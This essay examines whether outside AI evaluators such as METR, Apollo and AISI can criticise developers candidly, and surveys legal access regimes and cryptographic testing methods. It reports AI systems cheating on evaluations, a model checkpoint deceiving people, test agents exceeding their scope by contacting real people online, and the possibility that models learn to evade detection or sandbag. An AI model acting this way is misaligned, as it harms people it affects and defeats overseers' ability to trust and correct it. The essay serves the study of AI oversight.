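If evaluators behave like the supplier inspectors who were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before, they should also become milder as they get to know a company. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports became harsher instead. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that the evidence was strong enough overall to show that the risk of sabotage was low. In March 2026, METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. In May, it found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. This trend is hard to reconcile with growing deference, although the reviews covered different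 reports, so it may only mean that Anthropic's reports got weaker or its models harder to assess.

METR also made it harder for a developer to negotiate criticism out of a review before publication. Anthropic revised the 2025 report during METR's review, in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of the review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. The revisions improved the report, but the earlier counts appeared only in a footnote. For both of its 2026 reviews, METR published separate assessments of the original and revised reports, and recommended that readers start with the assessment of the original.

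Developers have reasons to tolerate criticism. Praise from an evaluator that praises everyone has little credibility, so a developer that wants credible evaluations has to accept some unfavorable ones. If OpenAI had dropped METR right after the cheating report, journalists would probably have asked why, and METR could have continued working with other companies. The best-known evaluators may therefore have more bargaining power than their lack of legal rights suggests.

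### Evaluations that nobody can count

The five findings come from evaluations that led to a public document. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the two organisations had an informal understanding that this review was only for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions or tone as a result. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". If OpenAI had blocked those conclusions, people judging METR's candour would have had one fewer critical report as evidence.

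METR's list of its risk assessments includes only published work. As of late September 2026, it had 19 pieces done in partnership with companies. Eighteen concerned only Anthropic or OpenAI, and the other was the four-company report. METR also said it had worked with Amazon to pilot risk assessments, but it listed no published assessment of Amazon. There could easily be an innocent explanation, such as a pilot that was never meant to be published, but readers can't tell from the list.

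A developer that refuses an evaluator leaves even less evidence, since the evaluator never learns anything it could report. Developers chose to work with every evaluator in the table. METR and Apollo may keep getting invited because they do good work, or because they express criticism in a way that developers tolerate. METR, for example, thinks it is "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for confidential material. An evaluator that refused any such check might never get started, so it wouldn't appear in a count of evaluators that had criticised a company and lost access.

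Developers can also restrict an evaluator's access without ending it. In November, after the cheating report and the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI invited METR back, but for narrower work than METR had proposed. After AISI and another cybersecurity tester, Irregular, reported incidents in August, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing and focus on higher-risk evaluations, according to CyberScoop. That is a reasonable response to tests in which agents targeted real people. But it could also mean fewer tests, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a given reduction was for safety or a reaction to embarrassing results.

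### Criticism that costs a developer little

Some alarming findings are also good publicity. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills and reported a sharp improvement over the previous model. That result might worry a hospital, but a company that wants to find flaws in its own software might want to buy the model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular also thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security, citing how deeply Irregular had been able to evaluate the model.

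AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra had the same double effect. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run. It also reports that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Engadget's headline leaves out both caveats. The model had already been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

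Capability findings are still some evidence of candour, because they too can burden the developer. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and its own rules then required tighter safeguards even for use inside the company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI paused non-compliant work until it met those requirements. But a developer that wanted to look both powerful and responsible could accept these restrictions.

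A finding that a model ignores its instructions is much harder to advertise than a finding that it is skilled, because customers don't want a programming assistant that attacks other people's software. OpenAI seems to have recognised this. In the safety overview at the start of the Astra system card, it praised the model for staying within its authorised scope and didn't mention AISI's finding. AISI's September result is therefore better evidence that an evaluator is willing to displease a developer than any of the reports on how skilled the models had become.

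Developers can also benefit from criticism of faults they can fix. In 2025, the American institute CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. About half the time, its team could take over the computer the agent was using by combining these flaws with another attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) rightly describes this as a successful collaboration. A report like this shows customers that the company looks for problems and solves them, but it doesn't show how the company would react to a problem it couldn't solve before a planned release.

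The August incident is hard to interpret for other reasons. AISI had to explain it to GitHub, where Mythos 5 had posted its code, and to other people the agents had contacted, so keeping it quiet would have been difficult. AISI was also partly responsible. It had given the agents open internet access without monitoring designed for the test, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the intended limits. OpenAI noted in its account that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI deserves credit for describing its mistakes openly, but they gave both developers a partial excuse. Publishing the report may therefore have strained AISI's relationship with them less than a finding that blamed only the models would have.

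Developers usually find criticism of their methods easier to accept than advice to stop. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of its reviews from October 2025 to May 2026, so Anthropic could correct its reasoning without changing its plans for any model. METR even found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour internally and told METR, and a company that could catch cheating would probably catch more dangerous behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection, and evaluators couldn't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems. This argument is sensible, but it also made a critical finding considerably easier for OpenAI to accept.

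Apollo's advice on Opus 4 is the only one of the five findings in which an evaluator told a developer not to deploy a model. It shows that Apollo was prepared to be blunt with a client, but it is weaker evidence of how Anthropic handles such advice, because Anthropic was always going to release a later version and could say that it had dealt with the main problem. One contributor to the discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic hadn't brought Apollo back to test the final model after such a warning. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* adds that an obvious fault can hide a subtler one. If obeying harmful instructions was only part of the reason the checkpoint deceived people, fixing the obedience could leave another cause in place, which a second round of Apollo's tests might have found.

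There is no public case in which an evaluator that relied on the developer for access advised against releasing a finished model, the developer had no fix ready, and the evaluator then got access to the next model. Such a case would be the hardest test of a developer's tolerance for unflattering findings.

### How far one report should change someone's mind

A critical report is good evidence of candour only if a less candid evaluator would have been unlikely to publish it. Suppose someone starts with even odds that an evaluator is fully candid. After a critical report, they should multiply those odds by the following ratio:

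P(critical report | fully candid) / P(critical report | not fully candid)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fully candid evaluators publish critical findings in 90% of their evaluations. Less candid evaluators might leave out only the most damaging points and still publish critical findings in 80% of theirs. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so one critical report raises the probability that an evaluator is fully candid from 50% to just 53%. If less candid evaluators publish critical findings only 30% of the time, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises to 75%.

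| How often less candid evaluators publish criticism | Probability of full candour after a critical report | After a report with no criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 30% | 75% | About 13% |

The values in the right-hand column are further from 50% than those in the middle one. If nearly every honest evaluation of a frontier model turns up something to criticise, a completely clean report should lower trust more than a critical one raises it.

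Several critical reports are stronger evidence than one. With the same invented figures, five independent reports would raise the probability to 64% in the first case and to over 99% in the second. But the five findings in the table aren't independent, since METR and AISI each produced two of them and an organisation's habits affect everything it writes. Counting each of the three organisations once gives probabilities of 59% and 96%.

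How much these unflattering reports show depends mostly on how a less candid evaluator would behave. If it would hide any serious problem to protect its access, such reports should be rare, so the record is strong evidence against that kind of dependence. If it would criticise methods freely but soften its wording or drop an awkward detail, nearly all of these reports could still exist. METR and Redwood Research have admitted that worry about discouraging developers affected how they drafted the Hugging Face report, which fits this milder kind of dependence. The worry that evaluators dare not criticise developers at all does look overstated, but the record does little to answer the worry that they soften or omit some of their criticism.

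The figures should also vary with the finding. About 80% seems plausible for METR's review in May, in which METR faulted Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion. AISI's result on Astra should count for more, because it cast doubt on OpenAI's description of the model. Apollo's advice might count for most, but Anthropic decided to publish it, so it is better evidence of what Apollo would write privately than of what Apollo could say in public without Anthropic's agreement.

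Missing evaluations could change the answer, even if the published reports stayed the same. Suppose that less candid evaluators publish criticism 30% of the time, and that five evaluations have led to published critical reports. If there was only one other evaluation and it was uncritical, the probability that these evaluators are fully candid is about 97%. If there were five others, all uncritical, the probability falls to about 1%, because fully candid evaluators would hardly ever produce so few critical findings in ten evaluations. But if those five had also led to critical reports, which developers then blocked, the evaluators might be fully candid.

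### Records that would settle the question

The most useful record would be a register of every outside evaluation begun. Raji and colleagues proposed a registry of audit reports, but that would miss evaluations that never produced a report. An entry made when the evaluation began could name the evaluator, the developer, the question, the expected publication date and whether the developer could block the report. A code name could stand in for an unreleased model, with the real name added later. If almost every entry led to a report, readers could mostly stop worrying about missing ones. Readers would also know which evaluators and developers to ask if, say, a tenth of the entries ended without explanation.

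The register should also include requests that developers refused, along with a broad reason such as security, cost or lack of staff. Evaluators could compare how long organisations waited for their next invitation after harsh and mild reports, how many models they could then test, and whether the terms became stricter. So few organisations do this work that a statistical comparison would take years to become reliable. Individual cases could be informative sooner, especially if a developer turned away an evaluator shortly after a damaging report and accepted a less experienced one for the same job.

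A register wouldn't reveal softened wording. Evaluators would have to keep their first drafts for that. METR does something similar when it publishes reviews of both versions of a risk report, but this mainly shows how the developer's document changed. An evaluator could deposit its draft with an outside body before the developer saw it. That body could later report, without publishing trade secrets, whether any conclusion had become weaker and whether the evaluator had given a good reason. Evaluators might soften the first draft instead, so this would catch pressure during a developer's review better than it would catch self-censorship.

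When an evaluator advises against a release, the record would need to include its recommendation, the version it tested, the developer's reply and the results of the same tests on the released version. For Opus 4, the public has everything except the results for the released version. Apollo could have supplied them if Anthropic had asked it to rerun the tests.

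## Access that does not depend on the developer's consent

Apollo Research could rerun its deception tests on the finished version of Claude Opus 4 only if Anthropic invited it back. Legislators have begun to create access that a developer can't refuse, and the laws differ most in who chooses the evaluator. Engineers are also building tools that let two parties run a test together without trusting each other. These tools make access safer to grant, but they work only if the developer takes part.

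### The European Union's power to evaluate

The strongest legal power is in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Office can act when the information a developer provides isn't enough to show whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. An alert from an official panel of scientists can prompt an investigation of systemic risks.

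Article 92 mentions access through an interface, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific:

- The Commission can request the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that employees have.
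- The developer must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation.
- The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did.

Under the 2026 agreements, no evaluator had all of this access, not even METR at Anthropic. The right to change a system's state would also let evaluators run the kind of steering experiment that only Anthropic has been able to run on Claude Mythos Preview.

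The Commission also chooses the evaluators. It can use its own staff or appoint outside experts through an open call, a standing list, the scientific panel or public procurement. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and whether the expert and developer have had contracts with each other in at least the past 12 months. A developer can object to an expert but can't veto one. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

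METR uses developers' models for free, and Apollo Research usually charges the parties it works for, so both might have to explain those ties. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties but doesn't automatically exclude anyone who has them. That seems sensible, because a strict ban could rule out most of the people who have evaluated a frontier model with inside access.

The EU rules help least with publication. Appointed experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the rules on their appointment give them no right to publish. The Commission generally can't disclose business secrets it obtains for proceedings that could lead to a fine. An EU expert could therefore see more than METR sees at Anthropic and tell the public less. But the Commission can act on what the expert finds. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the European market before opening proceedings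 if there appears to be a breach of the act and a risk of serious damage.

The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer might argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over models used only inside the company. The rules set out what the Commission may demand, but by December 2026 it had held this power for only four months, so there was little evidence of how forcefully it would use it.

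Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers recruit their own outside evaluators. If the Commission learns too little from their work, it can conduct its own evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act.

### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual third-party audits, starting in January 2028, of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit.

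The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but payment can't depend on the audit's results. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act's definitions don't cover this term, so it isn't clear whether a large consulting contract would count. Accenture's planned joint investment with Anthropic might be an early test of the rule.

The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. An Illinois auditor would therefore have a legal right to compare the published and unredacted versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report.

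The developer can insist that the auditor work on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act explicitly covers access to materials, but not interviews with staff or tests of the model. The auditor mainly judges whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the developer writes. A company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit without being very safe.

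The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But the act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted report that officials possess, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

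### California's registers of evaluators

California has passed two laws about AI evaluators. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Both became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026). The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify verification organisations under SB 813.

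These laws could make it harder for a developer to hire an obliging but unqualified auditor, but certification does not give an auditor the right to enter a company. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyses an early version of the bill, which set minimum standards for audits under other state laws. Such standards matter most when another law requires a developer to be audited.

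*California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The investigators spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If a law gave a certified evaluator the right to read 70,000 messages, the evaluator would still need someone to pay for the analysis, and a model that the company under investigation didn't build.

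### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require annual compliance audits much like those in Illinois, but would give auditors access to staff and systems as well as materials. The biggest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. This requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

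The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, a much broader question than whether the developer followed its own rules. The bill defines measures as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, so a developer would gain a lot from choosing the more optimistic one.

Several provisions would limit the developer's influence after it had made its choice:

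- The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before officials see it. Reports are due at least every six months.
- Security restrictions on the verifier must be narrowly tailored, and its report has to describe any important limit on what it could see.
- Officials can read the full report. If they think a public redaction is too broad, they can have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, review it within 30 days.
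- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.
- A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

Under these rules, an official could have read the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Refusing a verifier access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

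The bill would also give verifiers a reason to be strict. They would lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless they had reported the problem and recommended a suitable fix. But the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might persuade cautious firms to do the work, though losing the licence would then be the main penalty for carelessness.

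How a law defines an incident also affects whether it must be reported. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* notes that the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger compulsory reporting. California's existing frontier AI law, as Goyal, Cen and Ho read it, covers only narrowly defined incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Illinois counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, so a similar attack would be more likely to be reported to the government and lead to an extra assessment.

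Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, with no further action by early September. If it passed, it would replace part of the state legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk audits, and names the Illinois law as a target. Developers would not be required to have a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one able to take a client.

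| Question | EU Article 92 | Illinois | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates? | The AI Office or appointed experts | A third-party auditor | A verifier with a federal licence |
| What can they see? | Up to everything employees can, including weights | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems |
| Who chooses? | The Commission | The developer | The developer, from a licensed pool |
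| Who pays? | The Commission, when it hires experts | The developer, but not for a particular result | The developer hires; regulations would cover funding and conflicts |
| What does the public see? | Little that counts as a business secret | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report that officials can challenge |
| When does it start? | August 2026 | January 2028 | Only if Congress passes it |

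The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 gives evaluators no right to demand access, and a company that breaks its promise to work with an outside auditor faces no legal penalty.

### Running a test without exchanging secrets

Developers fear that evaluators will leak the weights, and evaluators fear that developers will learn their questions and train models to pass. A secure computing environment can address both worries. It uses a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read what is inside. A test could run as follows:

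1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a testing program and inspect its code. It will release only certain results, such as the share of questions on which the model gave dangerous help.
2. The processor loads the program, computes a kind of checksum called a hash, and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash. They now know that the agreed program is running on a genuine protected chip.
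4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each encrypted so that only the program inside the chip can read them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes everything else.

Besides querying the model, the program could read its activations or fine-tune a copy of it, so an evaluator could get much of the benefit of white-box access without holding the weights.

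Limiting how much output each test can release protects the weights even from a dishonest evaluator. If the limit is 1,000 bytes, an evaluator would need a billion tests to extract a 1,000 GB model. Small secrets are harder to protect this way, because a useful fact about the architecture might fit in a single sentence.

The same limits make it hard to investigate anything unexpected. UK and American researchers looking for sabotage often learn most by reading a strange transcript and following it up, but transcripts may contain the secrets the program is supposed to keep inside. The evaluator can ask for more detailed outputs, but then it has to negotiate again over what it can see.

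Both sides also have to trust the chip. A flaw in its design could expose the weights or the questions, and someone with physical access may be able to attack it. Large models need many chips, with protected connections between them. OpenMined's trials have so far covered only small systems.

Even a perfect chip would only show that the test ran on the weights the developer supplied. The developer could load a well-behaved model for the test and use a different one elsewhere. The program could publish a hash of the weights it tested, but someone would still have to check that the company's products and internal tools run on weights with the same hash.

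Secure environments could make the EU's power over logging more useful. The Commission can order a developer to stop recording its evaluators' questions, but it would be hard to confirm that all recording had stopped. A protected chip would prevent the developer from reading the questions at all.

### Proving which model gave an answer

In provable inference, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and supplies a mathematical proof with each answer. The evaluator can use the proof to check that a particular model produced the answer, without seeing that model's weights.

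The developer starts by making a commitment to the weights:

c = H(W, r)

Here W is the weights, r is a secret random number and H is a hash function. The developer publishes c, which reveals nothing useful about W. The developer can't later switch to different weights and claim they match, because finding other weights that give the same c would take an infeasible amount of computation.

The evaluator then sends an input, x. The developer returns an answer, y, with a proof that the model with the committed weights gives y when it receives x. A checking program takes c, x, y and the proof, and accepts or rejects the answer.

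Checking a model's computation can take far less work than running the model again. Most of that computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that grids A and B, each with 7,168 rows and columns, multiply to give C. Redoing this would take about 368 billion individual multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of zeros and ones, s, and test whether A(Bs) = Cs, which takes about 154 million. If C is wrong, this test catches the error at least half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new s, the chance of missing the error is below one in a million, and the checker has done less than a hundredth of the original work.

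This simple version requires the checker to see A, which might contain the weights. Provable inference uses cryptography to run similar checks on hidden numbers, but producing the proof takes the developer much more work than producing the answer. Rounding on AI chips is another complication, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines.

The developer could save work by committing to all its answers and then proving only a random sample that the evaluator chooses. If it had faked 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake.

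A proof of this kind would prevent the substituted answers that Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated. It could also cover activations, so a developer couldn't fake those either. If every answer came with a proof, unaffiliated testers could also tell from a new value of c that the developer had changed the weights.

But many important changes don't affect the weights. The changes that made Claude Code worse, for example, would have left c the same. A developer could also add a hidden instruction telling the model that it is being tested. The proof would still be valid, because the committed model did give that answer to the input with the hidden instruction included. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to its hidden instructions, filters and settings as well.

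Proving that the committed model is the one in use is harder. For a public product, evaluators could send questions through ordinary accounts and check that the proofs refer to the same c. The developer must not be able to tell which customers are evaluators, or it could use the committed model only for them. This check would not work for an internal model, because outsiders cannot send it ordinary questions. To rule out a second, secret model, evaluators would have to account for all the company's chip use, which is part of the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose.

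Provable inference relies less on chip makers than a secure environment does, but it needs much more computing power. Neither method can force a developer to commit to a model or load one, and neither shows whether the model is safe. A sandbagging model would still sandbag inside a protected chip, and the developer could truthfully prove that the model produced each wrong answer.

### Trade secrets, stolen weights and scarce experts

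Companies' most common objection to compulsory access is that it would expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho note that even access through an interface can let people infer features of a model, extract training data or train an imitation. Deeper access could reveal much more, and a developer can't make information secret again once a competitor has it.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the testers they hire to break into their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too sensitive for outsiders to read.

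Under these precautions, an auditor who can't copy records or take notes will struggle to analyse thousands of transcripts. If the auditor uses the developer's computers and models instead, the developer may be able to see what the auditor is searching for. An AI summary could also leave out an important detail, especially if the developer built the model that wrote it. The trade-secret objection is therefore a good reason to control what information leaves the building, but a weak reason to limit what an evaluator can see inside it.

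Theft of the weights is a more serious danger for anyone worried about catastrophic misuse. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, and a government office or small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a major AI company. EU rules require the Commission to assess an expert's security before appointing them. A safer rule would keep the weights where they are and let evaluators work, or run their programs, there. Most of the useful techniques, including fine-tuning and reading activations, would work this way.

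Regulators may also lack the staff to use their powers well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to the American institute CAISI before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute concludes that the requirement would bind "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". If CAISI were understaffed, developers would in effect only have to wait for the deadline to pass before releasing their models.

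Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on the government for expertise. They would add an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and thinks government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

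The small number of developers strengthens the case for public evaluators, because a private verifier with five possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. But public and private evaluators would draw on the same few experts, so choosing one over the other wouldn't solve the shortage. The EU's mix of its own staff and appointed outsiders looks like a reasonable compromise, as long as the Commission can pay enough to attract people with no ties to developers.

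### Audits that the developer still steers

A legal duty to undergo an audit doesn't make the audit independent. American law required Enron's audits, but Enron chose and paid the auditor. Developers in Illinois will also choose and pay their auditors. In addition, they will write the framework that the auditors check, set the conditions for reading documents and redact the published report. A strict auditor could find serious problems, but the developer could replace that auditor the following year.

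The FRONTIER Act would give officials more ways to notice a lenient verifier, since they could read full reports and order a second look. Congress's audit office would also report each year on how independent the verifiers were. But developers would still hire their own verifiers. The randomised trial of environmental auditors suggests an improvement, in which developers pay into a common fund and someone else assigns the verifiers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

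Of these laws, only the EU's takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. But the public may learn little about what the evaluators find. The Commission could reduce this problem without revealing trade secrets by announcing when it has completed an evaluation, which questions it asked, whether it received all the access it wanted, and what it concluded.
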